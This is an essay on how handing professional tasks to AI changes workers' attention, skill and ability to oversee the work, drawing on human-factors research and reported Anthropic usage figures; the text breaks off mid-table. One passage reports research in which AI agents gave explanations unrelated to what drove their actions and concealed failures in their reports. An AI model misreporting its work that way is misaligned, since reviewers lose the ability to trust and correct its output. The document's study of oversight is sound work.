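# How delegating professional tasks to AI changes worker attention, skill and oversight

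## What changes when professional work is handed to an AI system?

Delegating a task to AI means having an AI system carry it out while a person remains responsible for the result. For example, a lawyer might have a language model draft a contract and then sign off on the draft, or an engineer might describe a software fault to a coding system and later approve the repair. They now supervise the work by specifying, monitoring, checking and correcting what the system does.

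Part of that job is tuning, which means adjusting a system's instructions, context, thresholds, permissions or tests so that its later output improves. A lawyer who strikes a bad clause from a draft is correcting the draft, but if she also adds a line to the system's standing instructions to keep the clause out of later drafts, she is tuning the system.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift in the user's role from production to evaluation. Pilots and the operators of power stations and chemical plants went through this shift decades before language models became available, and much of the theory comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function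 that a person formerly performed. Defining automation by function is useful here because professionals can delegate some functions within a job and keep the others.

### One repair, done three ways

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how its own staff work. It gives fixing a broken export button as an example of a task for someone early in the job.

An engineer doing this by hand reads the complaint, presses the button to see it fail, and searches the code until she finds what she thinks is the cause. She chooses a fix, writes it, runs the tests and asks a colleague to read the change before she merges it into the shared code. She has perceived the problem, decided what to do and acted, and both she and her colleague have checked the work. She has also read a lot of code unrelated to the button, and may well need that knowledge later.

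According to Anthropic, people used chatbots between 2023 and 2025 to produce short snippets of code, which they copied into their text editors. An engineer working this way still finds the fault herself, because she has to know what to ask for. She types much less and shares the decisions with the assistant, which proposes lines that she reads and then accepts or rejects. She checks a few lines at a time, while the problem is still fresh in her mind.

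An AI agent plans and carries out several steps using software tools, with little human input between them. It takes the same complaint, searches the code, settles on a cause, edits the files, runs the tests, edits again if they fail, and returns a finished change. The engineer may first see the relevant code in that finished change. At Anthropic, Claude also does part of the checking, by automatically reviewing each proposed change before it can merge. In one incident the company describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

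Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends delegating only well-understood, self-contained tasks that the user has already learned to put into instructions by working closely with the system. He also assumes the user is expert enough to judge the results. Anthropic's engineers delegate tasks before they are that well understood. According to the company, Claude can take an underspecified problem, and people supply the goal but not the method.

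### How much has someone delegated?

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called this kind of arrangement supervisory control. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a computer repeatedly senses and acts without asking anyone. In the outer loop, a person plans the work, instructs the computer, watches the results, steps in when something is wrong, and learns from the episode. A pilot who enters a heading and an altitude is working in the outer loop, while the autopilot that moves the control surfaces runs the inner one. For the export button, the inner loop is the agent's cycle of editing and testing, and the outer loop is the engineer's request, her review and any later tuning.

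In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank described the division of labour between person and computer on a ten-step scale. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. One step higher, it acts unless the person objects in time. At the top, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

A single scale has trouble with something like a smoke alarm, which does all of the watching and none of the firefighting. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a finer description. Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, implementing the action), and each of them can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. The question of how much someone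 has delegated then has an exact answer, which consists of four settings. For the export button they look roughly like this, with checking added as a fifth row:

| Function | By hand | With suggestions | By an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information: the complaint, the code | Engineer | Engineer | Agent, starting from the complaint the engineer passes on |
| Analysing it: finding the cause | Engineer | Mostly the engineer | Agent |
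| Selecting a repair | Engineer | Assistant proposes, engineer accepts or rejects | Agent |
| Implementing it: editing files, running tests | Engineer | Engineer, pasting some of it | Agent |
| Checking before the merge | Engineer and a colleague | Engineer, line by line, and a colleague | Automated reviewer and an engineer who wrote none of it |

Checking is itself a small task. Someone has to read the change, understand it, decide whether it is good enough, and then approve it or send it back. A machine can do any of these steps too. An engineer who reads only the automated reviewer's summary has delegated most of the checking, even if the company's process chart shows otherwise.

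Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. They proposed judging a design by its effects on a person's mental workload, skill, complacency and situation awareness, which is the person's grasp of what is going on and what comes next. Their model describes an arrangement well, but it is less clear that it predicts how people will behave in one. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that models of this family may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from real-life observations.

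### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the classic case for worrying about the person in the outer loop. She was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument goes like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which can amount to "an arbitrary collection of tasks".
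2. The rest includes monitoring the automation and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it fails.
3. Taking over calls for practised skill and a current picture of the process. It may call for more skill than ordinary running did, since something has already gone wrong.
4. While the automation works, the operator gets no practice and builds no such picture.
5. Monitoring calls for steady attention to something that hardly ever goes wrong, and for knowing what correct behaviour looks like.
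6. Automation therefore leaves the operator a task that only a person actively in control could do.

She adds that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training those people.

Anyone can check some of what changes by listing the tasks that people still do. In AI development, these tasks do not look arbitrary or minor. Anthropic says that its people are still better at picking problems worth working on, knowing how far to trust a result and seeing when to give up on an approach. But these are the judgements of people who spent years doing the work by hand. Bainbridge worried about this in the automated plants of her day, which she suspected relied on the skills of former manual operators. Later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

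That worry rests on claims about human beings that need measurement. Bainbridge cites studies showing that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one sends it swinging around the target. She only asserts that unused skill decays, turning the first kind of operator into the second. This is plausible, but studies of deskilling, the loss of an ability a worker once had, would need to establish how fast it happens and whether it happens to radiologists and programmers as it does to control-panel operators. Her claim that useful knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback needs the same kind of test among beginners. She also reports that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. An engineer who opens an agent's finished change has had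 no such preparation, though in principle she could take the time for it.

The claim about attention is also empirical, but it applies less neatly to AI agents. Bainbridge relies on experiments from around 1950 in which people could maintain effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour when very little happened on the source they were watching. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, but the problem they describe is mostly too much output. Plans, tool calls and intermediate results arrive faster than users can meaningfully review them while also trying to get a job done. They argue that this kind of oversight degrades the overseer. Their position paper draws on other people's findings and some self-reports, so it sharpens the hypothesis but doesn't settle it.

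Bainbridge argues that if engineers gave a decision to a computer because human judgement was not good enough, a human monitor can reliably tell only whether the decision looks acceptable, not whether it is right. She calls this an impossible task. Her conclusion follows if checking an answer takes the same abilities as producing it, under the same time limits. That may often be true in a chemical plant, but it often isn't in software, where anyone can press the export button to see whether it works, and a code change can wait a few days. Bainbridge ends by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. How well people can supervise delegated professional work therefore depends a good deal on whether they have time and whether a check exists that is easier than the task.

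Researchers have kept returning to the paper. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist. Simkute and colleagues find one of them again in generative AI, which tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.

### The extent of delegation in late 2026

Anthropic has published an unusual amount about delegation among its own staff, but almost all of the numbers are self-reported, and the company sells the product they describe. It says that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. In its filing for a stock-market listing, the company put Claude's share of code contributions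 in September 2026 at more than 90%, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a "contribution" and that the company acknowledges in it that no third party has independently verified several of its operating metrics. The two percentages may well count different things, so they are not reliable evidence of a trend.

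The volumes of code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic said that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. For the third quarter, the filing gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 volume. Output may have jumped that much in a few months, but some of the increase could also come from a change in what was measured, from "typical" to "average" or from merged code to contributed code.

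A share of lines mostly measures implementation, the fourth of Parasuraman's functions, and doesn't show who chose the repair. Anthropic has a separate index for that, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. It rates the company's AI research and development on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of the work while a person gives it a broad instruction and supervises. Using internal records such as Slack messages, Anthropic put 26% of the work at the "leads" level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at "collaborates" or above, and none of the measured areas was fully autonomous. Like the 1978 scale, this one combines several functions into a single number.

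In the only outside review so far, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements for their own work. This is fairly consistent with an index in which most work is collaborative, but less consistent with the impression given by "90% of the code" without context. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to take more on trust than usual.

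Outside software, the evidence is thinner and also comes mostly from Anthropic. The company's Economic Index report draws on how people use Claude to estimate how much of each occupation Claude can perform. By this estimate, Claude is proficient in large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, but its success rate fell as tasks grew longer. The estimate covers what employers could delegate, not what they have delegated. In November 2026, Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. At one law firm, AI now writes the first drafts of some documents, and junior and senior lawyers correct them together, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese summary. Because the interviews are with paying customers of an AI company, they are better evidence of what delegation looks like than of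 how common it is.

Anthropic's own lawyers and sales staff also delegate work to AI. A Russian summary of the company's October 2026 study of its workforce, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), reports that the legal department was processing more contracts and each sales representative was selling more. By August, the interactive agents that employees directed were running for six times as long as the employees worked. Running time doesn't measure useful work, however, and the study could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of the company's rapid growth. Someone is also answerable for what those agents produce. Anthropic estimates that reading all the output of interactive Claude sessions could take some teams more than half of the working week.

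## What does a worker lose by no longer handling the material?

People who work directly on a material, whether wood pulp, a patient, a case file or source code, notice facts they weren't looking for and quickly learn how the material responds to what they do. A finished output usually omits both kinds of information. An engineer who reads only an agent's finished change misses the surrounding code she would have read while making the repair by hand. A lawyer who relies on a summary of a case file, even an accurate one, won't notice that the other side took three weeks to answer one letter, because she didn't ask about that.

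Someone who only wants the answer may not miss any of this. The loss matters more to a supervisor, who has to judge whether the answer is right and sometimes has to take over the work.

### From the plant floor to the control room

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, studied pulp and paper workers as they went through this change. *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes one mill's control room, where operators sat facing screens. Pulp operators had previously worked on the plant floor and judged the pulp partly by its feel and smell, but now they judged it from numbers.

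Zuboff calls the operators' older ability action-centred skill. A person acquires it by doing the work, uses it in the presence of the equipment, and seldom puts it into words. Operators responded to physical cues without having to reason about them, and managers spoke of the "art" of running the plant. Working from screens required what she calls intellective skill, a combination of abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. An operator holding a handful of pulp can feel that it is too wet, but one looking at a moisture reading has to know what the number normally is, where the sensor sits and what else could have changed the reading.

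In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones reprints the passages behind each main claim in Zuboff's book, which he had research assistants code phrase by phrase. In these passages, operators at first feel that they can no longer see or touch their work, and they distrust the electronic data. One says that the computer makes the job easier but also more complicated, because you have to know what a number means before you can trust it. Zuboff noticed that operators also kept wondering whether they had done something, because reading a symbol didn't give them the feeling of having done it.

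Workers also gained cleaner and safer work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of the book. Some operators also came to understand the plant in ways they couldn't have from the floor. Once they had worked out what the numbers stood for, they could study trends, underlying causes and how different parts of the process were related, which nobody can see or touch at any one spot. At one mill, operators could at first see the same costs and prices as management, and they used them to make very profitable changes. Operators didn't always keep such gains. One complained that managers took over what operators had been doing on a system of this kind because the managers needed something to show for themselves.

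Zuboff argues that the data meant nothing to operators until they could connect it to a real plant. Those who had spent years on the floor could draw on that experience. An operator who has only ever seen the screen needs some other way to learn what the numbers refer to. Some operators lost the connection or never made it. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer mentions people who relied so completely on the computer that they couldn't recognise a problem on the floor unless it also showed up on their screens.

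*Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) reports much the same thing from professionals. A regional bank auditor used to travel to branches, talk with people and examine the books. After the bank put its branches online, he received their figures at his desk. He said this was quicker in some ways, but he now had to build up a picture of each branch's system in his mind. "I may be auditing, but I don't feel like I'm auditing," he said. A data analyst at another bank felt that she didn't know her numbers until she had reworked them by hand, so her reports took almost twice as long as they should have. It's hard to say whether she was wasting her time, since the system did sometimes mangle or lose her data. A bank manager complained that new staff, who had never seen the manual procedures, were writing programs that didn't fit the way the bank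 worked.

Nearly all of this evidence is what people said while their jobs were changing. It shows that they felt cut off from the work, but not how much worse they did it. An auditor who doesn't feel that he is auditing may still catch as many irregularities as before. Later researchers could have tested this, but of the 186 articles that Burton-Jones found citing the book in leading information-systems journals up to 2011, 153 did so only in passing.

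### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The mill operators had what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. A person can likewise pick out a friend's face among thousands without being able to explain how. Weiss quotes Polanyi's remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell" and argues that this limits what an expert can convey to an AI system. To write a prompt, she has to turn an idea she can only partly put into words into explicit instructions, which never capture all of it. The instructions also direct her attention, so she becomes less likely to notice anything she didn't anticipate when writing them.

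Weiss also sees a benefit in this. When an expert states her idea and sees what the system makes of it, she may discover that she meant something else, and so understand her own task better. A radiologist who had never had to say what makes a shadow look suspicious might learn something by trying. But this benefit comes from working closely with the system, one exchange at a time. Weiss warns that an expert who delegates the whole task may accept the output and stop engaging with how the system produced it.

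Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, took the idea further in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), arguing that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up as they write, and that the program's text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of a task can do it and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue for it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows how its parts correspond to things in the world and why each part is the way it is. She can also see when a new requirement resembles something the program already handles. Naur thought documentation could never fully replace this understanding, because nobody can write down rules for recognising every such resemblance.

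Naur's best example concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full annotated text, extensive design notes and the original programmers' personal advice. Even so, in several important cases it proposed patches that ignored features the compiler already had for the purpose, which the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the existing structure. Years later, after other people had taken over the compiler, Naur found that the original structure was still visible but that later additions had made it useless.

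Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. If he is right, an engineer who approves an agent's repair gains new code but little of the theory behind it. The agent may not retain that theory either, because in a new session it may have only the code and whatever notes somebody saved.

One weakness of Naur's argument is that it relies on a couple of cases from his own experience. He was also writing long before anyone could ask a machine to read a whole codebase and answer questions about it. Claude's diagnosis of the crashing training jobs at Anthropic suggests that finding a fault doesn't always require someone who remembers how the system was built. But it is easy to check whether a crash has been fixed. Naur worried that patches would spoil the compiler's design, and a program with a spoiled design can pass every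 test for years before a later change proves unexpectedly hard. His argument therefore applies most strongly to work that other people will have to extend, and hardly at all to a script that is run once and thrown away.

### Measuring what a supervisor understands

Naur offered no way to measure how much of a program's theory someone has, but researchers can measure situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, defines it at three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. For the export button, perception means knowing which files changed and which tests failed, comprehension means knowing why the button broke, and projection means foreseeing what else the repair will affect. To measure awareness, a researcher can interrupt people mid-task, hide their displays and ask questions at each level.

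A person who has been watching a machine do a task may find it hard to notice a failure and take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. According to slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, the person has to keep track of both the state of the automation and the state of the system it controls. An engineer who steps in halfway through an agent's work likewise has to find out both what is wrong with the code and what the agent has already done to it.

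Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, staged such a takeover in the laboratory. Their participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. Endsley and Kiris compared five arrangements:

- The participant decided without help.
- The system recommended an option and the participant decided.
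- The system chose an option and carried it out if the participant agreed.
- The system carried out its choice unless the participant vetoed it.
- The system decided alone.

Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

After the automation failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding by hand. Slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Participants in the automated conditions still perceived the basic facts but understood less well what they meant. This loss was smaller when people kept more control.

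Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route must relate each fact to the goal, while someone watching a machine choose can take in the same facts without doing so. If they are right, giving a supervisor more data won't help much, because the participants who did badly already had the data. However, the experiment was a short laboratory task, and the harm it recorded was slower decisions. A few extra seconds can matter a great deal to a pilot but hardly matter to an engineer with a code change that can wait until tomorrow. Poorer comprehension is more worrying for the engineer, who must understand the change to judge it.

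Later experiments complicate the result. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, split a simulated control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and varied which of these the computer did. Thirty people took part, and the automation failed several times. While it worked, they benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. When it failed, people who hadn't been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. This result is directly relevant to coding agents, which now do much of the implementation.

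Yet Endsley and Kaber also found higher situation awareness and lower workload when the computer made the choice. People can apparently hand over a decision and understand the situation better, perhaps because they have more attention to spare for it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that few systematic studies have examined how the degree of automation affects people, and that their results are somewhat mixed. The experiments give good reason to expect people to lose some understanding when they stop doing a task, but they don't support the claim that more automation always reduces understanding.

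### Developers and the code they approve

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents push people out of the loop, citing interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues with developers who use coding agents. These developers had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and found it hard to locate and fix even simple problems. Experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts also relied too much on the agent when they worked slightly outside their own field, such as in a programming language new to them.

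As with the screens in Zuboff's control rooms, a developer can learn from a plan and a list of passed tests only if she knows enough about the code to interpret them. Even experienced developers over-rely on the agent when a language is new to them, which may be because they have less knowledge to interpret these with. This is an interpretation, though, and interviews can't show how much understanding these developers had lost. Reviewers have always read code that somebody else wrote, so to show that agents distance developers further from the code, a study would have to compare how well a developer understands an agent's change with how well she understands a colleague's.

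A colleague who wrote a change can usually explain why she did it that way and what she tried first. She has what Naur calls the theory, and a reviewer can get some of it by asking her. An agent will also answer such questions, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what had driven their actions, and concealed failures in their reports. A reviewer who hasn't worked on the code herself therefore can't safely rely on an agent's explanation instead, and has to check it against the code.

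Writing offers a more direct measure. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote accurately from what they had just written. Press coverage concentrated on their weaker brain connectivity, but the quotation results are better evidence of contact with the material, since they show whether people know what is in a text that carries their name. The sample was small, and nobody had to defend or revise an essay for a client, whereas a lawyer would presumably reread a draft before a hearing.

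### When distance does no harm

Every tool puts something between a worker and the material, but this doesn't always make the work worse, and some tools help the worker perceive more. Few programmers read the machine code that their compilers produce, and their programs don't suffer as a result. In 1816 the French physician René Laennec began listening to patients' chests through a tube, and he heard more than he had with his ear against the skin. Polanyi explained tacit knowledge with the example of a blind person who has learned to use a stick, and who stops noticing the pressure on her palm and feels the ground at the stick's far end. By this reasoning, an AI system could bring professionals closer to their material by showing them patterns that no one could find by hand, just as the screens did for some of the mill operators.

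This is a good argument that distance isn't bad in itself, but the medical examples also show what made the distance safe. Laennec learned what each sound indicated by comparing what he heard in patients with what he found when he examined their bodies after death. Polanyi describes a medical student who at first sees only the heart and ribs in a chest X-ray, while the expert beside him talks about features he can't make out. After some weeks of looking at X-rays and listening to experts, he begins to see the lungs. The blind person moves the stick and feels the result immediately. An agent that returns a finished repair an hour later doesn't provide this kind of practice, although the engineer can get some of it by running the code, changing a line and watching what happens.

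Compilers are different, because programmers can ignore the machine code without any such practice. The source code settles what the compiled program must do, and compilers rarely get it wrong, so a programmer can usually find out what the program does by rereading the source. A request in English settles much less. If an engineer asks an agent to fix the export button, the agent has to make dozens of choices that her request leaves open, and she can't find out what it chose by rereading the request.

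*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) defends a stronger version of the reply. It argues that people can responsibly use systems whose workings nobody can inspect, as long as they have well-trained judgement and know enough about what the system does. In its example, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human operator looks at the video, sees that the person isn't carrying a weapon, and nothing further happens. The operator doesn't know why the system made the mistake and doesn't need to know.

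Their example is persuasive, but the operator can exercise his judgement only because he has the video. If he had received just the label "threat", or a description written by the same system, even excellent judgement would not have helped him. He can be far from the workings of the machine because he is still close to the case. Wood and Rebera make a philosophical argument, mostly about soldiers, and they assume these people already have trained judgement. Within those limits they seem to be right, and debates about opaque AI would be clearer if people distinguished between distance from the machine's workings and distance from the case.

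Distance from the material does little harm if a worker can still reach it without relying on the machine's account and knows how to interpret what she finds. A bank auditor who works from online figures is in a reasonable position if he can still visit a branch when something looks odd, and has visited enough branches to recognise when something is odd. Zuboff's 1981 paper also mentions nurses who monitored patients from terminals instead of going to see them. That may be safe for a pulse rate, but it isn't safe for a change in the patient's colour or manner that no sensor records, unless someone also goes to the bedside.

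How much contact with the material a supervisor needs also depends on what work she still has to do. A manager who will only read a total doesn't need to see the invoices, but an engineer who will have to extend a program next year needs to understand much of its theory now.

Organisations could measure this. Using Endsley's method, they could ask supervisors what has happened in a live case, why, and what is likely to go wrong next. They could put the same questions to people who did the work by hand, then change a requirement or withdraw the AI system and see how each group copes. The supervisors' feelings would be a poor guide to the result. Zuboff's auditor, who no longer felt that he was auditing, might do well on such a test, while the mill operators who trusted their screens completely would fail it as soon as something went wrong on the floor.

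## Why do people miss errors in work that a machine has done?

A supervisor can have the whole case file, know how to read it, and still approve a machine's mistake. Psychologists have described at least four ways this happens. These arise under different conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another, although people tend to call them all complacency.

### Four mechanisms

The oldest finding is that people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals. In his Clock Test, observers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps, and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Their accuracy fell by about 10% within the first half hour and more slowly after that. Researchers call this decline the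 vigilance decrement. Bainbridge's doubts about human monitors draw on experiments of this kind.

Mackworth's observers had nothing to do except watch, and they couldn't pause the display or look back. An engineer reading an agent's finished change can do both, so the vigilance decrement is probably not her main problem. It is a bigger risk for someone who spends an afternoon following an agent's log live, watching for an error.

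When people are busy, they check a reliable machine less than its remaining errors warrant, which is called automation complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation on a personal computer. An automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed the same for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught far fewer of the missed malfunctions than those whose routine varied.

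When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so boredom can't explain the result. Participants with several tasks apparently moved their attention to the ones that visibly needed it, which is reasonable until the automation fails. In later experiments with automation about as reliable as real equipment, people monitored it badly and got worse as they gained experience with it. A lawyer who looks over an AI draft between client calls is in much the same position.

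Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) demonstrated both errors with students in a simulated cockpit. All the students had accurate gauges, and half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded about three times in five, while those without it responded almost every time. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, most of the students who had the aid followed the recommendation.

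Finally, people miss things because those things are rare, even in a short session with no machine involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one display in a hundred contained one, they missed 30% and decided much more quickly that a display contained no tool. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Cox (2026) writes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people who rarely find a target typically also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they demand more evidence before they report a target and give up the search sooner. Some of these misses are hasty, since people in one follow-up experiment often caught the mistake when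 they could correct their last answer.

How often people miss a target depends on how rare its particular kind is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for banned objects in luggage. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports, 30 of the 78 banned objects each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for objects that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs note that about 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but one specific sign of it, a distortion in the tissue structure, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Errors in delegated work may follow the same pattern. An agent might make some mistake in every tenth change, but a reviewer might see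 a wrongly handled refund only once a year.

Fewer errors can get through even when reviewers miss a larger share of them. At the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, someone checking 1,000 items would miss 35 targets if half of the items contained one, but only 3 if one in a hundred did. In the second case, though, the checker catches only 70% of the targets, compared with 93% in the first. An organisation that measured its reviewers when the machine made many errors would therefore overestimate the share they catch once it makes few.

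Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, so it helps to ask, for each one, what change would restore a person's performance if that mechanism were the cause.

| Mechanism | Conditions that produce it | Change that should restore detection |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | A long, uninterrupted watch for rare signals | A rest |
| Automation complacency | A machine that behaves consistently, and other tasks that compete for attention | Removing the other tasks |
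| Automation bias | A machine's verdict, or its silence, alongside the evidence | Withholding the verdict |
| Low-prevalence effect | Few items with an error of the kind in question | Making such errors more common |

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it. It appears in teams too, so a second person isn't a dependable safeguard. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both problems come from the way people allocate attention. A person may look straight at a gauge that contradicts the machine without taking in what it shows.

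### When the AI gives wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists for automation bias by having them rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system, but the researchers had made some of these ratings wrong. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated the mammogram correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones about 25%, and very experienced ones about 45%.

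*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and physicians' reasoning, reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when an AI system missed a cancer. Like Skitka's students, these readers took the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or from studies with weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The mammography experiment shows how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions, but not how often they will meet them. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez also covers, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than those without it, so a tool can help people overall even if it misleads them in the cases it gets wrong.

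The radiologists may not have known enough about how AI fails, but Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in Pakistan in 2025. Their 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training, including in how to evaluate a model's output critically. One group received ChatGPT's unaltered advice on six written cases and scored about 85%. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases, and these physicians scored about 73%. The training clearly didn't make the physicians immune to the errors. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled physicians would have done better alone.

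For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. He gave some recruiters a better AI system and others a worse one. Those with the better system spent less time on each application and followed its recommendations more readily, and their own assessments were less accurate. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect. Research on complacency predicts this pattern, but it depends on how good the machine is. If a system is nearly always right, a person who follows it blindly will beat most careful recruiters. The danger is greatest when a system is good enough for people to relax but still makes mistakes that they could have caught.

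### Thirty-six programmers and a faulty agent

In all these experiments, people received advice about a case and made the decision themselves. A coding agent instead returns a whole piece of work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check such work. They analysed data from 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers. Each participant used an agent to complete six short tasks, such as merging class timetables or adding up members' bills.

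The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect, which made the automatic checks fail and was pointed out in a comment. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions, with no time limit.

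In the billing task, the program had to subtract refunds from each member's total, but the agent's code ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this silent defect, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A participant could find it by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero but didn't.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left unresolved (79%).

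These participants kept checking, and in 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got and counted how many of the 43 unsuccessful ones ended at each point.

| How far the participant got | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
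| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

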